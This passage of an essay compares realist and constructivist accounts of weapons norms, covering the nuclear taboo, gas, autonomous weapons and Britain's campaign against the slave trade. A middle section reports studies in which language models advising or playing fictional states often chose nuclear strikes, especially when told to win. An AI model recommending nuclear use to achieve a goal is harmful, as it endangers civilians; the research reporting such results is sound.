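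A president might also worry about how friendly countries would react, as Truman did in Korea. NSC 68, an influential American policy paper of 1950, predicted that Americans would rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union but that a larger share of Western Europeans would doubt it was just. Schwartz's *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (2024) tested this kind of claim with three experiments in the United States and one in India that varied which country carried out the nuclear attack. Support was quite high whichever country attacked. People's support and moral judgments did not differ significantly between attacks by allies or partners and attacks by their own government.

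Support was lower when the attacking country was neither an ally nor a partner. Schwartz found the same drop for conventional attacks as for nuclear ones, so people seem to dislike outsiders using force of any kind, rather than applying a nuclear norm only to outsiders.

Schwartz's results weaken the claim that a country would lose its friends by launching a nuclear strike. They don't refute it, because his respondents were judging an attack on somebody else, while the Europeans discussed in NSC 68 expected any nuclear war to be fought over their own cities.

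Other researchers have found more restraint, particularly when the enemy could retaliate. Lauren Sukin found that most Americans and South Koreans opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea, even after those countries had threatened to use theirs. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russians were significantly more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than of a conventional one in a war with NATO in the Baltics. Schwartz considers these easy tests of the norm, because fear of retaliation would produce the same answers.

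Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery challenged the Iran experiment more directly in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020). They thought respondents had been given a good deal of information about saving soldiers and none about the law of war. When they repeated part of the experiment with added prompts to consider whether bombing a city was legal or ethical, support for the bombing fell. Schwartz cites similar effects from vivid descriptions of what the weapons do to civilians and from political leaders' statements against using them.

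It isn't obvious whether the experiment is fairer with or without a reminder of the rule. Reminding people just before they answer may push them towards the answer they think the researcher wants. But in a real crisis lawyers, allies, churches and newspapers would remind everyone of the rule, so leaving the reminder out isn't neutral either. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* describes a 2025 study in which Sagan and Valentino set hawkish and dovish arguments against each other, which is closer to a real debate. In Schwartz's view, none of the experiments that reduced support for nuclear use revealed anything like an absolute prohibition. They do suggest that the norm's force depends on somebody invoking it.

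### Would leaders answer the same way?

Schwartz lists three ways opposition to nuclear weapons could stop a leader from using them: the leader's own conscience, opinion at home and opinion abroad. The American surveys are good evidence about opinion at home. They suggest that a president who used a nuclear weapon to save many soldiers, against an enemy that could not retaliate, would probably not face a united and outraged public. They are much weaker evidence about a leader's conscience, because a survey respondent spends a few minutes on the problem, has no advisers and will not have to live with the decision.

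Surveys also present the gain as certain, which no adviser could guarantee. In the Iran scenarios, the bomb ends the war, whereas Truman's commanders in Korea could not tell him whether it would stop the Chinese army.

Reid Pauly studied people closer to real leaders in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018). He used the records of Cold War games in which teams of officials, military officers and other experts played out an imaginary crisis for the American government and argued over what to do at each stage. He found that the players were generally much more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the public appears to be in surveys.

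Pauly's result makes it harder to argue that leaders hold back only because voters would punish them, since the players were more cautious than the voters. It doesn't show that the players had internalised a taboo. The Soviet Union backed many of their imaginary opponents, and people who work on nuclear strategy know better than most how a small strike might escalate. The players also knew it was a game, which could have made them bolder than real leaders or more anxious to look responsible in front of their colleagues.

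Surveys and war games give the realist objection mixed support. Many ordinary people become less supportive of restraint as the gain from breaking it grows, much as realism predicts. But a substantial minority in most of these experiments, and a majority in some, supported restraint even when breaking it would have brought a considerable gain. The people closest to power seem to have been more restrained than the public, but it is unclear whether the norm was one of their reasons.

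### Weapons that choose their own targets

The nearest equivalent for AI is research on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In early polls, more Americans opposed these weapons than supported them, and campaigners argued that the weapons offended the public conscience. Michael Horowitz suspected that the polls had asked about the weapons without giving any context. For *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), he ran two survey experiments that gave people reasons to want them.

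Horowitz's respondents became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when doing so would protect American troops, and support also rose when the weapons performed better than the alternatives. These findings resemble those on nuclear weapons, with one important difference. Fear that others would follow led opponents of the nuclear strike to hold back, whereas Horowitz's respondents became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they believed that other countries or armed groups were already doing so.

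Horowitz's study is now ten years old, and his respondents were mostly imagining machines that did not exist. General opposition seems to have lasted for at least some years afterward. In an Ipsos poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published in 2021, about six in ten people across 28 countries opposed using autonomous weapons in war. More recent experiments suggest that this opposition is still conditional. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that Americans' attitudes depended significantly on whether they believed the machines made more mistakes than weapons under human control, and found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition.

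If that is right, opposition should weaken as the machines become more accurate. People who object because machines make errors can drop that objection without changing their values, but someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill has no reason to be reassured by greater accuracy.

Autonomous weapons are still an imperfect guide to a norm against delegating authority to AI, because an army can usually withdraw a weapon it regrets using, while delegated authority may be impossible to take back. A 2025 survey experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz is more relevant to delegation. According to Payne, whose work on AI is discussed below, they found that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. A government could therefore gain from delegation partly because it is hard to reverse.

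### Language models in nuclear crises

All these experiments studied what people would do, but researchers have recently put similar choices to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But models could influence the advice those people receive.

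In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models played 21 games against each other or against copies of themselves. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

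At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Claude used them in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war was much rarer and occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the game's accident simulation turned into a full nuclear exchange.

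GPT-5.2's games come closest to varying how much a player loses by showing restraint. In games with no deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, after which a losing position would become final, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. Payne suggests that its training to avoid harmful answers had created a high threshold for escalation but not a prohibition. Even in the games with a deadline, it described its strikes as limited to military targets, so it may still have shown some restraint in choosing targets.

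These games can't separate the effects of norms from those of deterrence, because both sides had nuclear weapons. Some of the instructions also encouraged aggression, for example by telling a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Payne admits that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other details in the stories. No humans played the same game, so we don't know how much of the escalation was due to the models rather than the game.

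Jensen and colleagues found far less nuclear use. They wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, about half of them on crisis escalation, and varied which real country the model was advising. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers to these scenarios, and Claude never chose it. The models threatened nuclear force much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

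On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues say that this difference need not be a bias, since countries have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes cited them. Three of the eight models chose nuclear threats or use more often, by between 4 and 8 percentage points, when they were also told that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response.

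Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, removed the possibility of retaliation. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in a board game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not acquire any. Launching guaranteed victory at no risk. Each model was told that its leadership expected it to win, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. The country would lose unless it launched in one version, was level with its opponent in another, and was already certain to win in the third.

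The results depended on the model and, for some models, on the language. When victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and never in Japanese. When the sides were level, the figures were 93 and 17 per cent. When launching was the only way to avoid defeat, Sonnet launched in at least 90 per cent of runs in both languages. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every condition. Touchent also found that telling Sonnet to reason in Japanese reduced launches from 93 to 37 per cent, even when the prompt was in English.

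Touchent's explanation is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons says more about their victims, and that the models learned this in training. The prompt contained no moral language, but Sonnet's reasoning in Japanese often mentioned moral costs and civilian lives. However, he could not inspect the training data, and a Claude model had translated the prompts, so small differences in wording may have contributed. He presented the scenario as a game because several models refused to answer when he asked them directly about launching a nuclear strike.

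GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which makes it possible to compare one model across very different settings.

| Study | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | A long crisis between two nuclear powers | Used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and all games with one |
| Jensen and colleagues | A single piece of advice to a real country | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers in escalation scenarios |
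| Touchent | A board game with no possible retaliation | Launched in 93–100% of runs, depending on the version and language |

This evidence doesn't establish whether GPT-5.2 has a nuclear taboo, because its restraint depended on how the researchers presented the decision. The same is partly true of people, whose answers about Iran changed when they saw a second target. None of the three studies gave people and models the same tasks, so we can't say whether the models were more easily swayed. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare the two, using a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options, and found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

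Some of the norm seems to survive when a machine makes the choice, because models learn from what people have written, including their restraint. In Touchent's game, when launching was the only way to win, Claude Opus 4.6 reasoning in Japanese accepted defeat in 57 per cent of runs. A realist would not expect this from a state. But the same model accepted defeat in only 10 per cent of runs in English, and an official who truly thought nuclear use was wrong probably would not change her mind because she switched languages.

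I think the greater danger is that whoever sets up the system can choose whether to include the norm. Truman's advisers brought up Asian and world opinion without being asked. Touchent's prompt left out civilians and instructed the models to win, and most of them showed little restraint on their own. A government that delegated such a decision could weaken the norm by leaving it out of the instructions, without openly rejecting it.

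The restraint that remained was also too inconsistent for other governments to rely on. Jensen and colleagues ran each escalation prompt five times, and the model gave the same answer every time on only 43 per cent of prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something else in others.

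## Do norms shape the interests that realists take as given?

In the survey experiments, researchers set the gain from a nuclear strike in advance. Constructivists think this leaves out an earlier step, because people must see some outcomes as worth having and others as costs before they can weigh a gain against a norm. They argue that norms help determine which outcomes people value and which they count as costs.

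### From norms to interests

One reply to the realists is that an interest is a judgement that something is worth having or avoiding, and people learn many of these judgements from the norms around them. If so, an analyst who explains restraint by interest may have included the norm in her explanation without noticing.

Suppose that in a world with no norm against gas, a general values capturing a town at 10 and expects losses of 6 from using gas, so he uses it. In a world with the norm, neutral countries would cut off trade with his government, which raises the expected losses to 8. He would also be ashamed of a victory won with gas, so he values it at only 7 and holds back. An analyst who studies only the second world will correctly report that the expected losses of 8 outweigh the gain of 7, but the norm helped produce both numbers.

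Realists can accept the rise from 6 to 8 if the neutral countries have material reasons for cutting off trade. They deny the fall from 10 to 7, because it would mean that the norm changed what the general wants. That change is also harder to prove, since nobody can observe how much he would have wanted the town if the norm had not existed.

In *Anarchy is what states make of it* (1992), Wendt applied this reasoning to the most basic interest in realist theory. Mearsheimer holds that states have reason to fear each other because no authority stands above them. Wendt had already argued that the lack of such an authority does not determine whom a state will fear. British missiles could have destroyed American cities during the Cold War, but American leaders worried about Soviet ones. They had learned from past dealings which country was a friend and which was an enemy. For Wendt, arming against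 everyone else is a practice that states have built up and could change. Differences in power explain part of the example, since Britain had far fewer missiles than the Soviet Union and depended on American protection. They don't explain why North Korea's small arsenal now alarms Americans more than Britain's larger one.

Martha Finnemore looked for evidence that states learn what to want. She asked why dozens of governments set up offices for science policy between the mid-1950s and the mid-1970s. If governments had set them up out of need, the countries with the most scientists and the largest research budgets should have done so first. She found no such pattern and concluded that UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and science, had taught governments that a modern state directs its own science.

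In a chapter of *The Culture of National Security* (Katzenstein 1996), Finnemore made a similar argument about humanitarian intervention. In the nineteenth century, European powers sometimes sent troops to protect Christians under Ottoman rule, but seldom to protect anyone else. By 1992 the United States was sending troops to Somalia, where it had little to gain. Military power explains why these states could intervene, but not why they came to think a wider range of people deserved rescue.

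Finnemore's examples show governments acquiring new aims, but not making large sacrifices for them. A science office costs little, and the United States pulled its troops out of Somalia within months of losing 18 soldiers in a battle in Mogadishu. A government may really hold an interest it has learned and still abandon it to avoid sacrifices that a realist would call small.

### How gas and atomic bombs became "weapons of mass destruction"

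In *Norms and Deterrence*, another chapter of the same book, Price and Tannenwald apply the argument to weapons. They ask why governments put gas and nuclear bombs in one class and call almost everything else conventional. The number of deaths does not explain this distinction. Tannenwald gives estimates of 80,000 to 100,000 killed in the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945, compared with 70,000 to 80,000 killed immediately at Hiroshima. Soldiers can also protect themselves against gas better than against most other modern weapons.

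In Price and Tannenwald's account, the stigma on gas owed much to luck. Delegates at The Hague accepted the 1899 ban largely because they thought it hardly mattered. After the First World War, chemical manufacturers wanted tariffs and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive, so both exaggerated what gas would do in the next war. Opponents of gas repeated these claims, and the public became frightened.

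At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously advised governments to treat gas like any other weapon. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed an outright ban anyway. The other delegates agreed, partly because they thought they were only repeating older promises. The treaty never took effect, but diplomats reused its clause on gas in the Geneva Protocol.

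In the 1920s, politicians could still defend gas as the more humane weapon. Senator David Reed complained that the Protocol would oblige American soldiers to blow their enemies up or bayonet them instead of blinding them for an hour. Sixty years later, Iraq denied using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and then pleaded self-defence rather than claiming that gas was humane. Price and Tannenwald take this as a sign that the classification had become more firmly established, because even Iraq did not want to try an argument that a senator had once made openly.

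The atomic bomb could have been treated as an ordinary weapon or as a forbidden one. Air force planners saw it as a better way to bomb cities, while a group of atomic scientists hoped in June 1945 that public opinion would rule it out, as it had ruled out gas. When reports of radiation sickness came out of Japan, the War Department played them down, apparently because officials feared the comparison with poison.

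Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime research office, then supplied the phrase that joined the two weapons. In November 1945 he drafted a statement for the American, British and Canadian leaders that called for an end to atomic weapons and all others "adaptable to mass destruction". Bush later recalled that he had mainly meant biological weapons. The United Nations adopted the wording, and in August 1948 one of its commissions defined the class as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapons that were comparably destructive.

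Once officials thought in these terms, they no longer valued some nuclear devices that might have had practical uses. The neutron bomb of the late 1970s produced less blast and more radiation than other nuclear weapons, so it might have killed soldiers while sparing nearby towns. Public protest helped persuade President Carter not to build it. The United States also gave up a scheme to use nuclear explosions for industrial work. It had doubts about whether the scheme was practical or clean, but Schelling thought the decisive objection was that even peaceful uses would get the world used to nuclear explosions.

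By contrast, the American-led coalition used fuel-air explosives, which spread a cloud of fuel and ignite it, against Iraqi troops in 1991. Military officials compared the blast to that of a small nuclear bomb, yet the weapons counted as conventional. The contrast with the neutron bomb is good evidence that classification affects what governments are willing to use. It isn't conclusive, because a general who fears that one nuclear explosion will lead to another has a practical reason to treat the two weapons differently.

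A stigma can also make some actors want to break the norm. A radiological bomb scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, and may be no more destructive than the explosives alone. Tannenwald suggests that terrorists might want one because using it would break a taboo, in which case the norm raises their payoff from breaking it.

### Reputation needs an audience

Leaders who hold back to protect their country's reputation are responding to other people's objections, some of which are moral. In May 1957 Dulles told the National Security Council that the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, believed "as a result of deep religious feelings" that using nuclear weapons was wrong. Dulles did not share this scruple. He was worried about American standing with its allies, which realists would count as a material concern. Yet using the bomb would have damaged that standing less if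 Adenauer had thought of it as ordinary artillery.

Adenauer had material reasons to oppose nuclear use in Europe, since any nuclear war there would probably have started in Germany. Those reasons explain less well why Dulles expected world opinion to object to nuclear weapons in local conflicts, many of which would be far from Germany.

The constructivist claim needs correcting, because a leader will hold back if he believes that others hold the norm, even if he is wrong. Every government might privately regard a nuclear strike as acceptable and still expect the rest to be outraged. Concern for their reputations would then restrain all of them until one tested whether the others would object. The experiments in which many Americans approved of a nuclear strike are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

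### What counts as crossing the line

Deterrence also relies on shared ideas. When a government threatens to retaliate for nuclear use, its opponent has to know which acts count as nuclear use. A test explosion over the ocean, a neutron bomb, or one of Cohen's nuclear-powered shells might count. Physics does not determine which acts do, so the two sides need to classify them in roughly the same way.

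They also need some idea of how much damage is too much. Price and Tannenwald point out that in the early years a few atomic bombs seemed enough to deter an enemy, whereas planners later thought deterrence required far more destruction. Part of the reason was material, because a larger enemy arsenal could destroy more of one's own weapons before they left the ground. But that doesn't explain why leaders find a given level of loss unacceptable.

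The superpowers relied on agreements as well as fear to avoid nuclear war. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, they set up a direct line between their leaders. In 1972 they agreed to limit missile defences so tightly that each side left itself open to the other's retaliation. As Tannenwald argues, this agreement made sense only if both governments already believed that nuclear weapons were for deterring war and that neither meant to strike first.

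This example supports less of the constructivist case than the other two do. A realist can accept that deterrence depends on shared understandings while denying that it requires anyone to find nuclear weapons abhorrent. Drivers also need a shared understanding of which side of the road to use, but they don't have to believe that using the other side is immoral in itself.

### The campaign to make nuclear weapons ordinary

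If powerful states could choose their norms, the United States would have ended the 1950s with one that treated nuclear weapons as ordinary weapons. In October 1953 the Eisenhower administration decided to treat them "as available for use as other munitions". Nuclear weapons were cheaper than large armies, and threats to use them would be more believable if people thought of them as normal. In December 1954 NATO adopted plans to use tactical nuclear weapons first against a Soviet conventional attack, and the United States shipped large numbers of them to Europe.

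Dulles led the public side of the campaign for about five years. He told reporters that atomic weapons merely continued a trend towards more destructive arms, and wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1957 that their use need not cause vast destruction. Western governments also watched peace groups and withheld information about fallout.

The policy got the military to plan for nuclear war, but it failed to make the public think of the bomb as an ordinary weapon. In 1957 Dulles conceded that world opinion was not ready for nuclear weapons in local wars, and that the United States would look like "a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier" if it used them. The next year Eisenhower estimated that two-thirds of the world and half of Americans opposed the policy. He remarked that the new thermonuclear weapons were less powerful than world opinion.

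This is Tannenwald's best evidence that the taboo arose partly against American preferences. It is also evidence against the most ambitious version of her argument, because Eisenhower and Dulles never came to share the taboo. They saw it as an obstacle and went on wanting what they had wanted before. Tannenwald acknowledges this, and dates the deeper effects mainly to the Vietnam War and afterwards.

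An incident in 1958 suggests how the change may have begun. During a crisis over two islands off the Chinese coast, State Department officials thought Dulles was too eager to use tactical nuclear weapons, so they gave him estimates of how many civilians would die. Price and Tannenwald think this made him less eager. If so, the option became less attractive to him without any change in the risk of retaliation. But most of the shift probably came from new officials taking over. Unlike Dulles, McNamara and Rusk already thought of nuclear weapons as different in kind from other weapons when they took office after 1960.

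### Did the norm come from power after all?

The Soviet Union had larger conventional forces than the West and relied less on nuclear weapons, so it stood to gain from a stigma on them. It regularly proposed a ban while building its own bombs. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council started a petition against nuclear weapons, which 500 million people signed. China's leaders supported it, hoping to discourage the United States from using nuclear weapons in Korea. On this reading, the taboo was a way for one great power to constrain another.

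Tannenwald accepts that Soviet propaganda mattered, but thinks Washington could have dismissed it if Western activists, poorer countries and United Nations bodies had not been making the same case. The timing supports her, since the protests grew fastest after the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954 spread fallout across the Pacific, and people would have worried about radioactive milk without Soviet propaganda.

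The realist argument also struggles to explain why the taboo prevailed. If power decides which norms prevail, the stronger side should usually get its way, but the United States was much stronger than the Soviet Union in the 1950s and did not. Soviet support for the taboo doesn't explain this, because in a contest between two great powers one of them will favour almost any result. Even a norm that began as propaganda could later shape what people want.

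### Can a larger gain change the interest back?

Realists have a stronger case when they say that a large enough gain can reshape any interest a norm has formed. In 1945 General George Marshall, the American army's chief of staff, proposed using chemical weapons against the Japanese. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, argues that taboos lose their influence over individuals when they conflict with other norms. A commander who has to choose between obeying the ban on gas and saving his own soldiers may come to see breaking the ban as a duty.

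Realists should welcome Dolan's explanation, even though it is about norms. A large gain in war nearly always comes with a duty to pursue it, because the gain consists of saved soldiers, a shorter war or a country's survival. The bigger the gain, the easier it is to find a moral reason for taking it. Poland, for example, joined the landmine ban in 2012 but gave notice in 2025, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, that it would leave.

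Wendt, as quoted by E-International Relations, concedes that states have objective security needs and that a state whose wants persistently depart from them will perish in the long run. He also accepts that a single predatory state can force its neighbours to behave as realists expect. Norms can therefore shape interests only within limits set by competition. For states those limits are loose, because conquest has rarely eliminated a state since 1945, and a state can hold a damaging belief for decades and survive.

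### Does the reply explain too much?

*Alternative Perspectives on National Security*, Katzenstein's introduction to the book, opens with the political theorist Brian Barry's charge that sociological explanations of politics suffer from "circularity and vacuousness". Price and Tannenwald are open to this charge when they argue that supposedly material reasons for restraint may matter only because a norm already exists. They can then treat an army's lack of gas training, a shortage of targets and a supply of good conventional bombs as effects of the taboo. If every material reason is explained as the effect of a norm, nothing could count in the realists' favour.

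Price and Tannenwald make a matching complaint that realists treat norms as "frosting on the cake" and conclude that a weapon was useless because it wasn't used. Both complaints are fair, so each side has to say in advance what it expects to find.

| What to look at | Evidence for constructivists | Evidence for realists |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | The stigma spreads first, and officials then lose interest in the weapon. | The weapon loses its value first, and the stigma follows. |
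| Weapons with similar effects | Officials reject one and accept the other because of how they class them. | Officials judge both by their results. |
| A sudden rise in the gain | Officials overlook the forbidden option, or refuse to develop it. | Officials soon reconsider it and find reasons to use it. |
| Countries facing similar threats | Those with different norms want different weapons. | They want the same weapons whatever their norms. |

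The order of events in Korea mostly supports the constructivists, because officials worried about the bomb's special horror when the Soviet Union could still hardly reach the United States. The contrast between neutron bombs and fuel-air explosives also supports them. The landmine withdrawals and Marshall's proposal support the realists on the effect of a sudden gain from abandoning restraint. Norway and Finland don't offer a good comparison of countries facing similar threats, because their borders with Russia are too different. Together, these cases suggest that norms do shape what governments want from weapons, most of all when governments give up little by showing restraint.

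### Could human decision become part of what an institution is for?

A chess player would win more games if she let a computer choose her moves. Most players don't see this as a missed opportunity, because winning at chess means choosing the moves yourself. Players who care about the game therefore sacrifice nothing by not delegating. Tournaments still have to search for hidden phones, because some people want the prize money more than the game.

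If governments, companies or professions came to see their own decisions in this way, a norm against delegating authority to AI would need much less enforcement, because people would no longer value what they could gain by breaking it. How plausible this is depends on what each institution is for.

The idea that norms shape interests is plausible for elected governments, because voters might think that a law no person had chosen was not self-government, however well it worked. Courts are similar, because a defendant may be owed a judgement by a person who answers for it, as well as a correct verdict. Armies are a harder case, since a country keeps one mainly to avoid losing wars. Several nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of nuclear decisions. This fits both the idea that command belongs to human leaders and, equally well, self-interest, because few rulers want a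 machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them.

Companies are the least promising case, because Wendt's concession about survival applies much more strongly to them than to states. A bank or a software firm may say that human judgement is part of its character, and its founders may mean it, but if it pays for human decisions while its rivals do without them, it can go bankrupt in a year or two. The firms that remain will be those with other priorities.

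Professions may have the best chance, because they train their members for years, teach them what good work is and can expel those who fall short. A young doctor or judge could learn that deciding is the job, as McNamara's generation learned that nuclear weapons were different. But a radiologist who insists that a person must read every scan is also protecting her income. She may still be sincere, and the gas departments of the 1920s show that selfish lobbying can strengthen a stigma that outlasts the lobbying. Her insistence is nonetheless weak evidence that a norm has shaped her interests. The evidence would be stronger if radiologists whose pay was guaranteed still refused to hand over the decision.

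The surveys on autonomous weapons are discouraging, because respondents seemed to care more about errors and soldiers' lives than about having a human decide for its own sake. But the respondents were members of the public answering questions about war, so the results do not rule out that judges or officers care more about having a human decide. For now, the argument that they could keep to this even when delegating to AI offered a large gain rests mainly on an analogy with weapons.

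That analogy has an important weakness. The nuclear taboo grew stronger with each year nobody used the bomb. In 1952 an American general, Kenneth Nichols, wanted to use nuclear weapons in Korea partly to show that the United States would use anything in its arsenal, which would have kept the bomb from acquiring a special status. Nobody has to make a similar proposal to normalize delegating to AI, because people already let software make small decisions every day, and each one that goes well makes the next seem more ordinary. The Hague delegates banned gas shells before any army had them, when the promise seemed to require no sacrifice. Governments that want to reserve decisions for humans have already missed the chance to act that early on routine choices, though perhaps not on the gravest ones.

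A profession's idea of its purpose could also lead its members to favour delegation. If doctors believe that the purpose of medicine is to cure patients, and a machine diagnoses better than they do, they may conclude that a doctor who insists on deciding for herself is failing her patients.

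## Has restraint ever held where breaking it would have paid well?

Most of the restraint described so far concerned weapons that governments had some practical reason to avoid. A closer comparison for restraint that would be profitable to break is a case in which people knowingly gave up a large gain and watched others take it. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade comes closest.

### What abolition cost Britain

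British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar. Parliament nevertheless banned the British slave trade in 1807. In 1833 it voted to free the slaves in the colonies, and the navy kept trying to stop other countries' slave ships until Cuba banned slave imports in 1867.

Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost Britain 1.78 per cent of its national income every year from 1808 to 1867, or slightly more than one year's income in total. About 5,000 British people also died, mostly of disease. By comparison, Norway, the most generous foreign aid donor of the late twentieth century, gave about 1 per cent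 a year.

Very little of this was spent on the campaign itself. Patrols, courts and diplomacy took 0.05 per cent of national income, and compensation to slave owners another 0.09. The rest was lost trade, lost customs revenue and higher sugar prices. (The items in Kaufmann and Pape's table add up to 1.95 per cent, and match their total only if the lost exports to West Africa are left out.) Most of the cost was therefore profit that Britain chose not to earn, which makes the campaign a good example of costly restraint. The estimate is uncertain, though, because nobody knows how much the colonies would have earned with a steady supply of new slaves.

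Meanwhile, rival American, French and Spanish merchants took over much of the slave trade. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies and more than tripled in competing slave economies.

The British knew that opposing slavery was costing them money. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. The £20 million in compensation for slave owners was expected to require a 4 per cent rise in taxes for ten years. From 1835 to 1846, duties that protected sugar grown by free workers cost British consumers at least £5 million a year.

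### Was the slave trade dying anyway?

The historian Eric Williams gave the best-known materialist explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that the sugar islands declined after the American War of Independence because of exhausted soil and foreign competition, while British manufacturers wanted larger markets than the Caribbean could offer. On this view, Britain abolished the slave trade once it no longer needed the trade.

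Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still valuable when Parliament ended it. The West Indies' share of British overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent in 1803–07, the period in which abolition passed. Kaufmann and Pape regard Williams's decline thesis as discredited. A reviewer in the *New York Review of Books* thought Drescher had undercut a vital part of it, but that later work by David Eltis could be read as reformulating some of Williams's central points. Some Caribbean historians have continued to defend Williams.

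The sugar duties are good evidence against him. If slave labour had stopped being profitable, free-grown sugar would not have needed protection from slave-grown sugar. When Parliament equalized the duties in 1846, sugar production and the demand for slaves rose sharply in Brazil and Cuba. British restraint also had limits, since consumers who had put up with expensive sugar for eleven years then got the cheaper kind, even when slaves had grown it.

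### Other realist explanations

The patrols brought Britain few strategic benefits, although French and American critics suspected that it wanted an excuse to search their ships and control the seas. The West African bases were thousands of miles from the valuable sea routes, and the searches damaged relations with France, which Britain wanted as an ally.

Britain might also have wanted to deny its competitors the slaves it had denied itself. But by the late 1830s, few British people besides the West Indian planters would have gained much from this, and the planters had lost their political influence.

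A realist could more plausibly call the 1807 decision a mistake. Abolitionists expected other countries to follow Britain quickly, and until 1814 the policy required little extra effort, because Britain was at war with most slave-trading nations and would have attacked their ships anyway. But this doesn't explain why Britain persisted for another fifty years after other countries failed to follow.

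Domestic politics explains much of that persistence. The core of the antislavery movement were Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, who worshipped outside the Church of England. They made up about 21 per cent of the electorate after the reform of 1832, more than the usual gap between the two main parties. Governments that cared little about slavery gave the Dissenters what they wanted in order to stay in office, which Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll". In 1841 a government fell over its proposal to let in slave-grown sugar.

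So politicians often acted out of self-interest, but realism still has trouble explaining the case. Opposing slavery won elections only because many voters believed in the cause, and those voters paid higher taxes and sugar prices like everyone else. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), Gwee and Tan studied the parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that ideology was the main reason MPs supported keeping them.

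The Dissenters' reasons were partly self-interested. Many thought that slavery was corrupting England and that God would punish the whole country for it, so they saw opposing it as prudent. Some took the loss of the American colonies as evidence that the punishment had begun. Their fear worked much like deterrence, except that the threat did not come from another state. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that concern for foreigners alone is almost never enough to make a society accept such costs, and that costly moral campaigns are more likely when people see them as part of reforming their own country.

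### Abolition by gunboat

Many other countries signed treaties against the slave trade and then let slavers use their flags, so they had not simply come to share Britain's view. Slavers shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic each decade from 1811 to 1850.

Britain bribed and threatened these governments, and treated the weaker ones more roughly. In 1839 Parliament authorized the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and three years later Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil gave way within months. Yet when the United States objected to British searches in 1841, and again in 1858, Britain backed down. Britain also had to accept France's suspension of its search agreement in 1845.

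Kaufmann and Pape attribute about 80 per cent of the reduction in the slave trade to direct British efforts, and the rest to independent French and American decisions. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes the resulting network of treaties as one of the first international treaty regimes, founded on the idea of enforcing a humanitarian norm, by military force if necessary.

The norm against the slave trade worked differently in different countries. Many British voters held it as a moral conviction, while Brazil's government followed it mostly to avoid the Royal Navy. Denmark, which decided to end its slave trade before Britain did, acted partly because it expected the larger powers to ban the trade and then put pressure on smaller ones. Realists can easily explain Denmark and Brazil, but not why the strongest naval power used its ships to suppress the trade. Without that, the other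 countries would have had much less to fear.

### Three technologies

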